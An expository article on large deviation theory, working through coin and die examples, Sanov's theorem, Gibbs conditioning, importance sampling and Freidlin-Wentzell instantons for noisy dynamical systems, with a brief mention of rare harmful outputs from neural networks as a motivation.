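# Dominant pathways to rare events: Gibbs conditioning, instantons, optimal fluctuations, and rare outputs of neural networks

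## The claim and the ideas needed to state it

Large deviation theory is the branch of probability theory that deals with very unlikely events. It describes how fast the probability of such an event shrinks as a system grows or its noise weakens, and what the system looks like when the event does happen. An unlikely event can usually come about in many ways, each with its own small probability. The theory's central claim is that when some parameter is large, such as the number of samples or the inverse of the noise strength, the most likely of these ways accounts for nearly all of the event's probability.

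A dominant pathway is a way of reaching a rare event that accounts for nearly all of the event's probability. Where one exists, we can estimate that probability from the most probable route alone, instead of adding up every route. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) lists uses that range from heat currents in a metal rod to proteins that change their folded shape and sudden transitions in the climate. The idea also appeals to people who worry about neural networks, which may produce a harmful output only once in a million queries. If a few internal mechanisms caused nearly all such outputs, researchers could look for those mechanisms and remove them. Whether the mathematics applies to neural networks in this way is an open question.

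Physicists credit Ludwig Boltzmann with the first result of this kind, in 1877, and Albert Einstein later expressed the probability of a fluctuation through the entropy. The mathematical theory grew out of insurance. Harald Cramér, a Swedish statistician and actuary, wanted to calculate the probability that the sum of many claims would be far from its mean, where the bell curve is no longer reliable. Cramér (1938), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, found that this probability falls exponentially in the number of claims. Ivan Sanov extended the result from averages to whole distributions in 1957, and S. R. S. Varadhan gave the theory its unified form in 1966. Varadhan received the Abel Prize for this work in 2007.

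### A hundred tosses of a fair coin

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, the chance of at least 70 heads is about 1 in 25,500. This event can happen in 31 ways, if we count each number of heads from 70 to 100 as one way, but these ways are far from equally likely. Given that the event has happened, the chance of exactly 70 heads is about 59%, of 71 heads 25%, and of 72 heads 10%. The chance of 75 or more heads is less than 1%.

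A formula for these chances follows from counting. Each particular sequence of n tosses has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that a fraction s of the tosses are heads is the number of sequences with that fraction, times 2⁻ⁿ. Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, simplifies the count with Stirling's approximation for factorials, n! ≈ nⁿe⁻ⁿ, and arrives at

P(fraction of heads = s) ≈ exp(−n I(s)), with I(s) = ln 2 + s ln s + (1 − s) ln(1 − s).

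The rate function I(s) is the exponential rate, per toss, at which the probability of outcome s decays as the number of tosses grows. It is zero at s = 1/2, the typical outcome, and rises on both sides to ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for all heads or all tails. At s = 0.7 it is 0.0823.

At that rate, the exponent for 100 tosses is 8.23, and exp(−8.23) is about 2.7 in 10,000. The true probability is 3.9 in 100,000, so the exponent alone overestimates it by a factor of about seven. The discrepancy comes from what the crude version of Stirling's formula leaves out. *Large deviations* (Varadhan, 2008) works the same example with the finer version, which adds a term of −½ log n to the logarithm of the probability. For 100 tosses, the finer formula divides the chance of exactly 70 heads by about 11.5. Adding the chances of 71 or more heads multiplies the result by about 1.7. The net correction is the prefactor,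 the factor in front of the exponential.

The prefactor matters a good deal when computing the probability itself, but its relative effect on the exponent shrinks as the number of tosses grows. With 1,000 tosses and a threshold of 700 heads, the exponential overestimates the probability by a factor of about 21, compared with about seven for 100 tosses. But the probability has dropped to about 9 × 10⁻³⁸, and a factor of 21 is small next to 37 orders of magnitude. The decay rate per toss computed from the true probability, −(1/n) ln P, is 0.101 for 100 tosses, 0.085 for 1,000 and 0.083 for 10,000, approaching the value of the rate function.

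The bell curve gives a probability of 4.8 in 100,000 for 70 heads in 100 tosses, which is close enough for most purposes. For 700 heads in 1,000, its answer is almost ten times too large. The bell curve replaces I(s) with a parabola, which equals 0.08 at s = 0.7 instead of 0.0823, and the effect of this small error on the probability grows exponentially with the number of tosses.

### Why the largest term rules

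The step from "exactly 70 heads" to "at least 70 heads" involves a sum of exponentials, and the rule for such sums is where the dominance of a single pathway comes from. Take N terms of the form exp(−n aᵢ). Their sum is at least as large as the largest term, and it is at most N times the largest term. Take logarithms and divide by n, and these two bounds differ by only (ln N)/n. If N grows more slowly than exponentially, that difference shrinks to nothing, and

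−(1/n) ln Σ exp(−n aᵢ) → the smallest of the aᵢ.

This is the Laplace principle. Burenev and colleagues state it for sums and for integrals, where the same reasoning applies to the largest value of the integrand. The coin example has 31 terms, and (ln 31)/100 is 0.034, which is not yet negligible compared with 0.0823. For 1,000 tosses there are 301 terms, and (ln 301)/1,000 is below 0.006.

The general definition builds this rule in. An average Sₙ obeys a large deviation principle with rate function I if, for an event B (a set of values that the average might take),

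−(1/n) ln P(Sₙ in B) → the minimum of I(s) over all s in B.

The probability of an event falls exponentially as a parameter grows, at a rate set by the most likely way for the event to happen. Because the limit may not exist for some sets, mathematicians replace it with an upper bound for closed sets and a lower bound for open sets. The large parameter can be the number of samples, the length of time over which one averages, or the inverse of the noise strength when a particle has to climb out of a valley. For the particle, each "way" is a whole path in time. For the share of eigenvalues of a random N × N matrix that lie above some threshold, the exponent grows as N².

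The claim about how the event happens follows from comparing the probabilities of two events. The probability of at least 72% heads decays exponentially at a rate of 0.1002 per toss, against 0.0823 for at least 70%. The difference is only 0.0179, but it is multiplied by n in the exponent, so the ratio of the two probabilities shrinks exponentially as n grows. Among runs with at least 70% heads, the proportion that also have at least 72% is about 16% for 100 tosses and about 1.6 in 100 million for 1,000 tosses. For any fixed margin, however small, the share of these runs that exceed the threshold by at least that margin approaches zero as n grows.

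As the number of tosses grows, the fraction of heads becomes certain, but the exact count does not. Just above the threshold, each count is about 3/7 as likely as the one before, whether there are 100 tosses or a million. The threshold count therefore has about 4/7, or 57%, of the conditional probability, and this share never approaches 100%. The argument also needs a unique minimum. If the event were "at least 70 tosses show the same face", outcomes near 70 heads and outcomes near 70 tails would each have half of the conditional probability. The large deviation principle would still hold with the same exponent, but there would be two dominant pathways.

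### Relative entropy and tilting

The number 0.0823 has another reading, and most of the theory's practical value comes from it. Suppose that P and Q are two distributions over the same outcomes. The relative entropy of Q with respect to P, which many authors call the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

D(Q||P) = Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)].

The relative entropy D(Q||P) measures how unlikely samples from P are to look like samples from Q. If Q is a coin with a 70% chance of heads and P is a fair coin, then D(Q||P) = 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.0823. This is also the exponential rate at which the probability of seeing about 70% heads from a fair coin decays with the number of tosses. Varadhan notes that this is no coincidence, and Sanov's theorem is the general result. The order of the two distributions matters, since D(P||Q), the rate for seeing about 50% heads from the 70% coin, is 0.0872.

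The 70% coin is also the answer to a different question: how should one change the fair coin, as little as possible, so that 70% heads becomes the normal outcome? The standard tool is tilting. One multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and rescales so that the total is one:

P_k(x) = e^{kx} P(x) / E[e^{kX}].

E is the average under the original distribution, and k sets the strength of the tilt. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, tilting gives the fair coin a heads probability of eᵏ/(1 + eᵏ), which is 70% when k = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847. Cramér's formula for an average of independent samples gives the rate function without counting sequences, as I(s) = max over k of [ks − ln E(e^{kX})]. At s = 0.7 the maximum is at the same k, and I(0.7) = 0.593 − 0.511 = 0.082, as before. The ratio of 3/7 between the probabilities of neighbouring head counts is e⁻ᵏ.

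Using a 90% coin for the first 50 tosses and a fair coin for the rest also makes 70 heads in 100 tosses typical, since the expected number of heads is again 70. But the total relative entropy with respect to a fair coin is 50 × 0.368 = 18.4, more than twice the 8.23 for a 70% coin used throughout. Varadhan describes the rate function as the entropy needed to change the probabilities so that they concentrate on the "wrong spot", with the smallest such entropy giving the true rate.

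The tilted coin also describes what the rare runs look like. Among runs of 100 fair coin tosses with exactly 70 heads, each toss has a 70% chance of being heads. The tosses are not quite independent, since after one head only 69 remain for the other 99 tosses and the chance of heads on the next toss is 69.7%, but this difference fades as the run gets longer. A stretch of the rare run therefore looks very much like a stretch from a 70% coin. The general result, called Gibbs conditioning, is that given a rare average, individual samples behave as if they came from the distribution with that average that is closest to the original one.

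### Estimating the probability with a loaded coin

Someone who did not know the binomial formula could estimate the chance of 70 heads by tossing, but with a fair coin this is slow. The event occurs about once in 25,500 runs of 100 tosses, so an estimate with a standard error of 10% takes roughly 2.5 million runs. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with n, as Touchette (2011) points out in *A basic introduction to large deviations*.

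Importance sampling avoids this. It draws samples from a different distribution, the proposal distribution, under which the event is common. To correct for the change, it weights each sample by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. For example, if we replace the fair coin with one that lands heads 70% of the time, about 55% of runs reach 70 heads. A run with exactly 70 heads gets the weight 0.5¹⁰⁰/(0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰), which is exp(−8.23), and each further head multiplies the weight by 3/7. Runs with fewer than 70 heads count as zero. The expected value of the average over all runs is the correct probability, 3.9 in 100,000, and about 400 runs give a standard error of 10% of that probability.

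The ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to the rare event. Touchette shows that it would give the exact answer with zero variance, but writing it down requires the probability being estimated. The tilted distribution is a usable substitute because the restricted distribution comes to resemble it as n grows.

A proposal that makes the event frequent by the wrong pathway can be worse than none. With a 90% coin, practically every run has at least 70 heads, compared with 55 in 100 for a 70% coin. But those runs have around 90 heads, and a run with 90 heads has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶. Most of the event's probability under the fair coin comes from runs with 70 or 71 heads, and the 90% coin gives exactly 70 heads only once in 54 million runs. An estimate from 1,000 runs would typically be thousands of times too small, and nothing in the sample would reveal the mistake, since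 the event happened every time.

### How finely one describes the event

So far, "the way in which it happens" has meant a number of heads. If it instead means a particular sequence of tosses, there is no dominant pathway. About 3 × 10²⁵ different sequences of 100 tosses contain exactly 70 heads, and a fair coin gives each of them the same probability. Given that the event has happened, each of these sequences has a chance of about 2 in 10²⁶.

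The Laplace principle applies only when the number of ways grows more slowly than exponentially. This holds for head counts, of which there are only n + 1, but not for sequences, since there are 2ⁿ of them and (ln 2ⁿ)/n stays at 0.693 however large n becomes. Touchette's review makes the connection to entropy, which is the growth rate of the number of configurations. A result of 70% heads is far more likely than any single sequence because an enormous number of equally unlikely sequences produce it. Each sequence has probability exp(−0.693n), and the number with 70% heads grows as exp(0.611n), so the probability of 70% heads decays at a rate of 0.082 per toss, which is the value of the rate function there.

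Some finer descriptions still work, such as the number of heads in each half of the 100 tosses. Of the runs with 70 heads in total, 98% have between 30 and 40 heads in the first half, and about 9 in a million have 45 in the first half and 25 in the second. So it is true that the surplus of heads is spread evenly over the run, and this describes how the event happens in more detail than the total does. Mathematicians get from a finer description to a coarser one with the contraction principle: as the number of tosses grows, the probability of a coarse outcome decays at the smallest exponential rate among the finer outcomes that produce it. Touchette reports that the literature often calls this least improbable finer outcome the dominating or optimal point.

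Choosing the wrong level can also give a misleading pathway, rather than an undefined one. Suppose the coin is loaded so that heads has a 60% chance, and the event is still at least 70 heads in 100 tosses. The sequences now differ in probability, and the most likely one is 100 heads in a row. It is about 190,000 times as likely as any given sequence with 70 heads, but it contributes almost none of the event's probability, because there are about 3 × 10²⁵ sequences with 70 heads. Nearly every run that reaches the threshold has 70 heads or slightly more, scattered evenly among the tails.

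## What is proved for independent samples

A coin has only two outcomes, so the number of heads describes a run of tosses well. When samples can take more values, we can use the histogram, the share of samples that took each value, which keeps everything except the order of the samples. Two theorems make the idea of a dominant pathway exact for histograms. Sanov's theorem gives the exponential rate at which the probability of an atypical histogram falls as the number of samples grows, and the Gibbs conditioning principle describes the individual samples in the runs that produce such a histogram.

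### Sanov's theorem

Suppose that we draw n independent samples from a distribution P, and that the event we care about depends only on the histogram. The event then corresponds to a set Γ of distributions, for example all distributions over the faces of a die with an average of at least 4.5. Let D(Γ||P) be the smallest relative entropy D(Q||P) of any Q in Γ. Sanov's theorem is the limit

−(1/n) ln P(histogram in Γ) → D(Γ||P).

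The distribution in Γ that attains the minimum, P*, is the closest distribution to P that satisfies the condition.

The samples must be independent and come from the same distribution, but they can be numbers, vectors or whole paths in time. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) proves the theorem for all of these. As with any large deviation principle, the limit holds if the bounds for closed and open sets agree. Averages of unbounded samples need more care, because a tiny share of enormous values can move the average while barely changing the histogram. *Deviations Bounds and Conditional Principles for Thin Sets* (Cattiaux and Gozlan) gives a version that covers such averages if the tails of P fall fast enough.

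For finitely many outcomes, the proof extends the counting argument from the coin example to histograms. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (Balsubramani, 2024) reconstructs Boltzmann's version of this proof. The probability of a histogram Q is exp(−nD(Q||P)) times a factor that changes only polynomially with n. The number of possible histograms also grows polynomially, so the Laplace principle applies and the histogram with the smallest D(Q||P) sets the rate. A hundred throws of a die have about 97 million possible histograms, against 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ sequences. That is still too many for the crude argument to be useful for 100 throws, since (ln 97,000,000)/100 is 0.184, about as large as D(Q||P) in the example below. At 10,000 throws, the same quantity is 0.004.

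A sharper bound avoids the problem for many events. A set of distributions is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member (strictly, the theorem needs mixtures of infinitely many members too). Any condition that an average be above, below or equal to some value gives a convex set. For such sets, Yu shows that

P(histogram in Γ) ≤ exp(−nD(Γ||P))

at every n, with no counting factor. Yu credits this proof to the information theorist Imre Csiszár, whose 1984 paper is also the source of the main bound on the individual samples.

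### Jaynes's die

The standard example comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. He asked what probability we should give each face of a die if we know only that its average over many throws was 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Jaynes chose the distribution with the highest entropy among those with an average of 4.5. Balsubramani shows that maximising the entropy is the same as minimising the relative entropy when the original distribution is uniform, as it is for a fair die. Jaynes's answer is therefore also the P* for a different problem, in which we throw a fair die n times and the average happens to be at least 4.5.

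To find P*, we tilt the fair die until its average is 4.5. This takes a tilt of k = 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as likely as the face below it. The probabilities from one to six are then 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. The relative entropy with respect to the fair die is 0.178 nats (natural-logarithm units) per throw. For 100 throws, exp(−17.8) is about 2 in 100 million, and the true probability can't be higher, by the bound for convex sets. Yu also gives a formula for the prefactor, which lowers this estimate by a factor of about 12, to about 1.5 in a billion.

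Many other distributions have an average of 4.5. For example, six could have a probability of 0.5 and each other face 0.1, which is perhaps what most people would imagine if they heard that a die had come up high. The relative entropy of this distribution to the fair die is 0.294 nats per throw, which is 0.116 more than the minimum for this average. Over 100 throws, that difference makes it about 100,000 times less likely than the distribution with the minimum, on the exponential scale. Throwing only fours and fives, in equal numbers, has a relative entropy of 1.10 nats per throw.

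The Gibbs conditioning principle extends the result for histograms to individual samples. Given the event, the joint distribution of any fixed number m of the samples approaches that of m independent draws from P* as n grows. Cattiaux and Gozlan state that the relative entropy between these two distributions goes to zero if Γ is convex and closed, and if the minimum relative entropy to the original distribution is finite and is the same over the interior of Γ as over all of Γ. If Γ is not convex but still has exactly one distribution closest to the original, the principle still holds in a weaker sense, with convergence of the averages of bounded continuous functions.

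According to *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (Cator and Ferrari, 2026), Vasicek first proved such a result for a single sample and particular events. Csiszár extended it to several samples and a wider class of events, and Amir Dembo and Ofer Zeitouni later gave it its present name. *Asymptotic Behavior of a Sequence of Conditional Probability Distributions* (Cheng, Qian and Zhu, 2019) traces the reasoning to Boltzmann. In his problem, the faces of the die are the energy levels of a gas molecule, the average is the energy per molecule, and P* is the exponential law for the energies at a given temperature. In 1902, Gibbs started from a small system in contact with a large heat bath and did not derive the exponential form.

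### Csiszár's bound

To explain why the throws in a rare run should look like independent draws from P*, Csiszár compares two distributions over whole runs of n samples. One is the conditioned law, the distribution of the run given that the event happened. The other is the distribution of n independent draws from P*.

Conditioning on an event removes every run outside it and multiplies the probability of each remaining run by 1/P(event). The relative entropy of the conditioned distribution with respect to the original is therefore exactly −ln P(event).

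Now take any run in the event and ask how much more likely it is under P* than under P. For the die, the logarithm of this ratio is k times the total of the throws, minus a constant. It equals nD(P*||P) when the average is exactly 4.5, and it is larger when the average is higher. So it is at least nD(P*||P) for every run that remains. Subtracting this from −ln P(event) gives

D(conditioned law || n draws from P*) ≤ −ln P(event) − nD(P*||P).

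By Sanov's theorem, the right-hand side grows more slowly than n. If the run is split into n/m blocks of m samples, its relative entropy with respect to independent draws is at least the sum of the relative entropies of the blocks. The event does not depend on the order of the samples, so all blocks have the same conditioned law and therefore the same relative entropy. Each block's relative entropy is then at most m/n times that of the whole run.

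For the die and 100 throws, the right-hand side is about 2.5 nats for the whole run, or 0.025 nats per throw. Pinsker's inequality, which uses relative entropy to bound differences in probability, then implies that each outcome's probability on a single throw is within 11 percentage points of its value under P*. The actual error is far smaller. In runs of 100 throws with an average of at least 4.5, about 35.1% of the throws are sixes, compared with 34.7% under P*.

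The bound is small per sample, but the total does not vanish. If the event is an average of exactly 4.5, the bound becomes an equality, as Balsubramani states for all events of this type. For the die, the relative entropy of the whole run is then about 3.6 nats at 100 throws and 5.9 nats at 10,000, and only the value per throw tends to zero. Balsubramani also writes that the relative entropy of the whole run tends to zero, but this doesn't follow.

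### What convexity does

A convex set can't have two closest distributions. If it did, an equal mixture of the two would also be in the set, and since relative entropy is strictly convex, the mixture would be closer to P than either of them. Convexity also gives an inequality that resembles Pythagoras' theorem. For every distribution R in Γ,

D(R||P) ≥ D(R||P*) + D(P*||P).

Any R whose relative entropy with respect to the sampling distribution is only slightly larger than that of P* must therefore be close to P*. For the die with sixes on half of the throws, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the extra 0.116 nats is exactly that die's relative entropy with respect to P*.

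Now suppose the event is that the average of the throws is at least 4.5 or at most 2.5. The set of distributions that meet this condition is not convex, because mixing one that has a high average with one that has a low average can give an average of 3.5. Two distributions in the set are equally close to the fair die's distribution, and closer than any others. They are mirror images of each other, and each has a relative entropy of 0.178 nats per throw with respect to the fair die.

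| Face | Runs with a high average | Runs with a low average | All runs in the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.347 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.240 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.114 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.079 | 0.159 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.054 | 0.201 |

When the event happens in a long run, its throws follow either the high distribution or the low one. The last column pools all such runs and does not match any of them. Its average is 3.5, so a run with that histogram would not be in the event. Throws in the same run are also no longer close to independent. The chance of a six is 20% in the pooled runs, but if one throw is a six, the chance that another throw in the same run is a six rises to 31%, because a six makes it more likely that the run is a high one.

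Grendar's *Gibbs Conditioning Extended, Boltzmann Conditioning Introduced* extends the principle to events with several closest distributions, when each sample has finitely many possible outcomes. The conditioned samples then follow a mixture of these distributions, which Grendar compares to the coexistence of ice, water and vapour at the triple point. Grendar also claims that the distributions have equal weights, which is true by symmetry for a fair die. The general claim has only a sketched proof, and it conflicts with Yu's formula, in which two routes with the same exponent can have different prefactors.

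Waiting times show how much the prefactor can matter. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, and the event is that the average of n waiting times is at least 2 minutes or at most about 0.406 minutes. The lower threshold is chosen so that the probabilities of both averages decay at the same exponential rate, 0.307 nats per sample. Yet by Yu's formula, when the event occurs, the average is short in about 63% of runs and long in 37%, and these shares don't even out as n grows. This example is outside Grendar's setting because there are infinitely many possible waiting times, but the prefactor also varies when there are finitely many outcomes.

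### How far the approximation reaches

The basic principle covers a block of fixed size from a growing total of n samples. Cattiaux and Gozlan note that refinements allow the block to grow with n, and Csiszár's bound shows roughly how fast it can grow. For the die, −ln P(event) − nD(P*||P) grows like half the logarithm of n, because the prefactor shrinks like 1/√n. The approximation therefore holds for blocks of m throws as long as m ln n is small compared with n. If a million throws average at least 4.5, any 1,000 of them are within 0.007 nats of independent draws from P*, and the approximation gives the probability of any event involving only those 1,000 throws to within 6 percentage points.

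Several more precise versions exist. *Gibbs principle with infinitely many constraints* (Chaintron, Conforti and Reygner, 2024) lists a 1996 paper by Dembo and Zeitouni among the main quantitative results. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) gives an explicit bound on how fast m may grow, which it describes as missing from Csiszár's more general theorem. *A Maxwell principle for generalized Orlicz balls* (2020) uses a version for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

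No refinement can extend the independence approximation to the whole run. If we make 100 independent draws from P*, their average falls below 4.5 nearly half the time, but in the conditioned runs it never does. *An Abelian theorem with application to the conditional Gibbs principle* (Cao, 2013) makes the same point about blocks whose length is close to n.

The principle as stated can't be applied to events with probability zero. With 101 throws, for example, the average can't be exactly 4.5, since the total would have to be 454.5. For samples from a continuous distribution, an exact average has probability zero at every n. The usual remedy is to allow a small margin around the condition, let n go to infinity, and then shrink the margin. Cattiaux and Gozlan instead shrink the margin as n grows, and they prove that, for conditions on averages, the principle holds if the margin stays above c/√n,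 where c depends on the spread of P*. For the die, c is about 1.5, so the margin at 101 throws must stay above about 0.15 on either side. This is reasonable because the average of n draws from P* varies by about that much.

Cao considers the opposite extreme, in which the required average grows with n. The tilted distribution then also changes with n, so there is no fixed P* to converge to. Cao shows that the conditioned joint density of any fixed number of samples still approaches a product of tilted densities, with a relative error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. The proof requires tails that fall faster than exponentially and an average that does not grow too quickly. For a Weibull distribution with shape parameter 2, whose tail falls like exp(−x²), the average must grow more slowly than the fourth root of n.

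The samples need not all have the same distribution. Cator and Ferrari consider independent variables that take non-negative whole-number values, each with its own log-concave distribution. Log-concave means that the square of each probability is at least the product of the two neighbouring probabilities, which rules out distributions with several peaks or heavy tails. Given an atypically large sum, the distribution of each variable approaches a tilted version of its original, with the same tilt for all variables.

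Suppose half of a large set of coins are fair and the other half land heads 10% of the time, so the expected share of heads is 30%. If the actual share is at least 45.3%, the fair coins behave as if they landed heads 70% of the time, and the others as if they landed heads 20.6% of the time. The tilt multiplies every coin's odds of heads by 7/3.

Cator and Ferrari also need a condition that in most cases means that the variance of the sum grows without limit. In their example, the variables are normal with variances 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The total variance is only 2, so fixing the sum cuts the variance of the first variable from 1 to 1/2. Tilting a normal distribution leaves its variance unchanged, so the principle fails. The condition also rules out condensation, in which a single variable takes up the whole excess, as can happen with heavy tails. Their proof bounds the conditioned distribution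 between two tilted distributions, one slightly too low and one slightly too high, that converge to the same limit. It doesn't use relative entropy.

Other extensions relax the assumptions about the form of the event or the independence of the samples. Chaintron and colleagues allow infinitely many conditions, such as one for every moment of a random path, and do not require them to be convex. The closest distributions still have an exponential form, but there may be more than one if the conditions are not convex. Cheng and colleagues study a small part of a larger system and allow strong correlations between it and the rest. They also find an exponential weight, with an additional term for the interaction.

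### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose the 17th throw in one of these rare runs is a six. The Gibbs conditioning principle gives the probability of this, about 35%, but it does not explain why it happened. The die was fair on every throw, and sixes are more common in these runs only because we selected the runs with a high total.

It is also hard to say which throws were responsible for the event. A typical run of this kind has 35 sixes and a total only slightly above 450. In about six runs out of seven, changing any one six to a one would bring the total below the threshold, so each six was necessary and none contributed more than the others.

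The calculation also takes P as given. Someone who saw 100 throws with an average of 4.5 would have good reason to suspect a loaded die, since a fair die gives such an average only about 1.5 times in a billion. A die loaded according to P* would produce much the same histogram, so we cannot tell from the histogram whether the die is fair or loaded.

The limit also doesn't show how large n must be. With ten throws, the chance of an average of at least 4.5 is 3.9%, while the exponential estimate gives 17%. Sixes make up 37.2% of the throws in those runs, fairly close to the limit of 34.7%. Csiszár's bound applies at any n, but here it guarantees only that the error is below 27 percentage points. It also requires the probability of the event, which is unknown in most applications. Cattiaux and Gozlan say they know of no explicit bound on the speed of convergence for thin events.

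When n is finite, the event can also happen by a route whose probability decays only slightly faster with n than that of the most likely route. Suppose the event is that the average of n throws is at least 4.5 or at most 2.45. The probability of the low average decays faster by 0.019 nats per throw, so the theorem implies that the high average dominates as n grows. With 100 throws, however, about one in eight of the runs in which the event occurs still has the low average. With 1,000 throws, the share is about 5 in a billion.

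## What is proved for paths in time, and how physicists calculate the optimal fluctuation

Histograms leave out the order of the samples. For a molecule that changes its folded shape, or a particle that climbs out of a valley, the order is what we want to know, so the description has to be a whole path in time. The standard model is a system with a fixed rule of motion and a little noise:

dX = b(X) dt + √ε dW.

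The drift b(X) is the velocity that the system would have at position X without noise. W is Brownian motion, whose changes over separate time intervals are independent and follow a bell curve with variance equal to the interval's length. The number ε sets the strength of the noise, and the large parameter is 1/ε.

### The action of a path

Suppose that for a short time Δt the system moves with a velocity v that differs from b. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, derives the cost of this from the bell curve. The noise has to supply the difference, so ΔW must equal (v − b)Δt/√ε, and the probability density of such a change is proportional to exp(−|v − b|²Δt/2ε). Noise in separate intervals is independent, so the densities multiply and the exponents add. A path x(t) that lasts from time 0 to time T then has a probability of about exp(−S/ε), with

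S = ½ ∫ |dx/dt − b(x)|² dt.

S is the action of the path, which is zero if the path follows the drift and positive otherwise. Any single continuous path has probability zero, so "the probability of a path" here means the probability of staying inside a narrow tube around that path.

Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell made this argument rigorous around 1970. They proved that the random path obeys a large deviation principle with the action as its rate function. This means that for a set A of paths, −ε ln P(path in A) tends to the smallest action of any path in A, with the usual separate bounds for closed and open sets. The basic version assumes that the drift at any two points differs by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.

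The path of least action that realises a given rare event is the instanton. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) state in *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory* that, given that the event has happened, the probability that the path stayed within a small distance δ of the instanton throughout tends to one as ε goes to zero. As with the coin, this holds because paths to the event that stray farther than δ have an action larger by at least a fixed margin. The result requires that only one path minimises the action.

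Other kinds of noise lead to other actions. In a chemical reaction, the noise comes from the random timing of individual reactions, and ε is one over the volume. *Large Deviations in Stochastic Dynamics* (Cirigliano, Piñeros and colleagues, 2026) shows that the action is then no longer quadratic and that Gaussian noise doesn't capture the large deviations. Suppose a cell makes molecules at a constant rate and each one decays at a random time, with 1,000 present on average. The exponent for finding 2,000 is 386. Gaussian noise with the same variance gives 378, which makes the event about 3,500 times too likely when only the exponential factors are compared.

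### The equations for the instanton

To find the path of least action, write θ = dx/dt − b(x) for the push that the noise has to supply, and take one dimension for simplicity. Now change the path by a small amount η(t) that is zero at both ends. The push changes by dη/dt − b′(x)η, so the action changes by ∫ θ(dη/dt − b′η) dt. Integrating by parts turns this into −∫ (dθ/dt + b′θ) η dt. At the minimum it has to be zero for every η, which leaves two equations:

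dx/dt = b(x) + θ,  dθ/dt = −b′(x) θ.

In several dimensions, the transposed matrix of derivatives of b replaces b′. The equations have the form of Hamilton's equations in classical mechanics, with momentum θ and conserved energy H = bθ + ½θ². They are awkward to solve because one condition applies at the start of the path and the other at its end, so researchers search for the instanton numerically for most systems.

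In one dimension the energy also equals ½[(dx/dt)² − b²]. A path that leaves a stable point from rest has zero energy, so its speed equals the speed of the drift everywhere. It can move with the drift, which requires no noise, or against it. A path that moved against the drift more slowly would have to resist it for longer, and a faster one would need a stronger push from the noise.

### The linear case in full

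In the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the drift b = −x pulls the system back to zero in proportion to its distance from zero. Suppose the process has been running for a long time and is at level a at time 0. We want the path that most likely brought it there.

Since b′ = −1, the second equation becomes dθ/dt = θ, and θ = ceᵗ for some constant c. The first equation is then dx/dt = −x + ceᵗ, with solutions x = (c/2)eᵗ + ke⁻ᵗ. The term with e⁻ᵗ grows without limit as we go back in time, so k must be zero, and x(0) = a gives c = 2a. The instanton is therefore

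x(t) = a eᵗ for t ≤ 0.

The push along this path is 2aeᵗ, twice the current height. Half of it cancels the drift and the other half moves the system upwards. The action is ½ ∫ 4a²e²ᵗ dt = a². This agrees with the exact answer, since in the long run X has a normal distribution with variance ε/2, so its density at a is proportional to exp(−a²/ε).

Climbing from zero to a at constant speed has an action of at least 1.077a², reached when the climb lasts 1.7 time units. If a = 1 and ε = 0.01, the extra 0.077 makes this climb about 2,300 times less likely than the instanton, counting only the exponential factor. With ε = 0.1, it is about half as likely.

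A time limit also raises the action. If the system starts at zero and must reach a at time T, the solution of Cirigliano and colleagues gives an action of a²/(1 − e⁻²ᵀ) with the noise strength used here. (They write the noise as √(2ε) dW, as many authors do, which halves every action.) The action is 16% above a² for T = 1, but only 0.25% above for T = 3.

Because the process is linear, we can also calculate how far the real paths stray from the instanton. Given that X = a at time 0, the position at an earlier time t has a normal distribution with mean aeᵗ and standard deviation

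√((ε/2)(1 − e²ᵗ)).

For a = 1, the mean one time unit before the arrival, at t = −1, is 0.37. The spread is 0.21 when ε = 0.1 and 0.07 when ε = 0.01. With the stronger noise, about 4% of the paths that lead to 1 are still below zero at that moment, compared with about 1 in 90 million with the weaker noise.

Yet the event is rare even with the stronger noise. The chance of finding the system at 1 or above is 3.9 in a million when ε = 0.1 and about 10⁻⁴⁵ when ε = 0.01. An event can therefore be quite improbable and still have no sharply defined path, because the theorem guarantees a narrow tube only as the noise goes to zero.

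### Escape over a barrier

The quasipotential V(x, y), named by Freidlin and Wentzell, is the smallest action of any path from x to y, whatever its duration. For a system with one stable point x₀, the long-run density at x falls as exp(−V(x₀, x)/ε), so the quasipotential serves as an energy landscape even for systems that have no energy function.

The theory's best-known result concerns the time it takes to escape from a valley. The mean escape time grows as exp(V/ε), where V is the lowest value of the quasipotential on the valley's boundary, measured from the stable point at the bottom. The exit location concentrates at the boundary point where the quasipotential is lowest. Yan explains that the starting point within the valley doesn't matter because the system relaxes to the bottom long before it escapes, in a time that hardly depends on ε. Most of the time before escape passes in failed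 attempts, and the action measures only how unlikely the final, successful climb is.

When the drift is the downhill slope of a potential, b = −∇U, we can find the cheapest path without solving any equations. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden do this by completing the square:

½ ∫ |dx/dt + ∇U|² dt = ½ ∫ |dx/dt − ∇U|² dt + 2[U(end) − U(start)].

The last term depends only on the endpoints. The remaining integral is never negative, and it is zero if dx/dt = +∇U, which is the path of steepest ascent. So the uphill path with the least action is the downhill path reversed in time, and its action is twice the difference in height. In the linear case, U = x²/2 and the action is a², as before. For the double well U = ¼(x² − 1)², with valleys at −1 and 1 and a barrier of height ¼ between them, the action for crossing is ½, because the descent into the other valley adds nothing. The exponential factor in the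 escape time is then exp(5), or about 150, at ε = 0.1 and exp(10), or about 22,000, at ε = 0.05.

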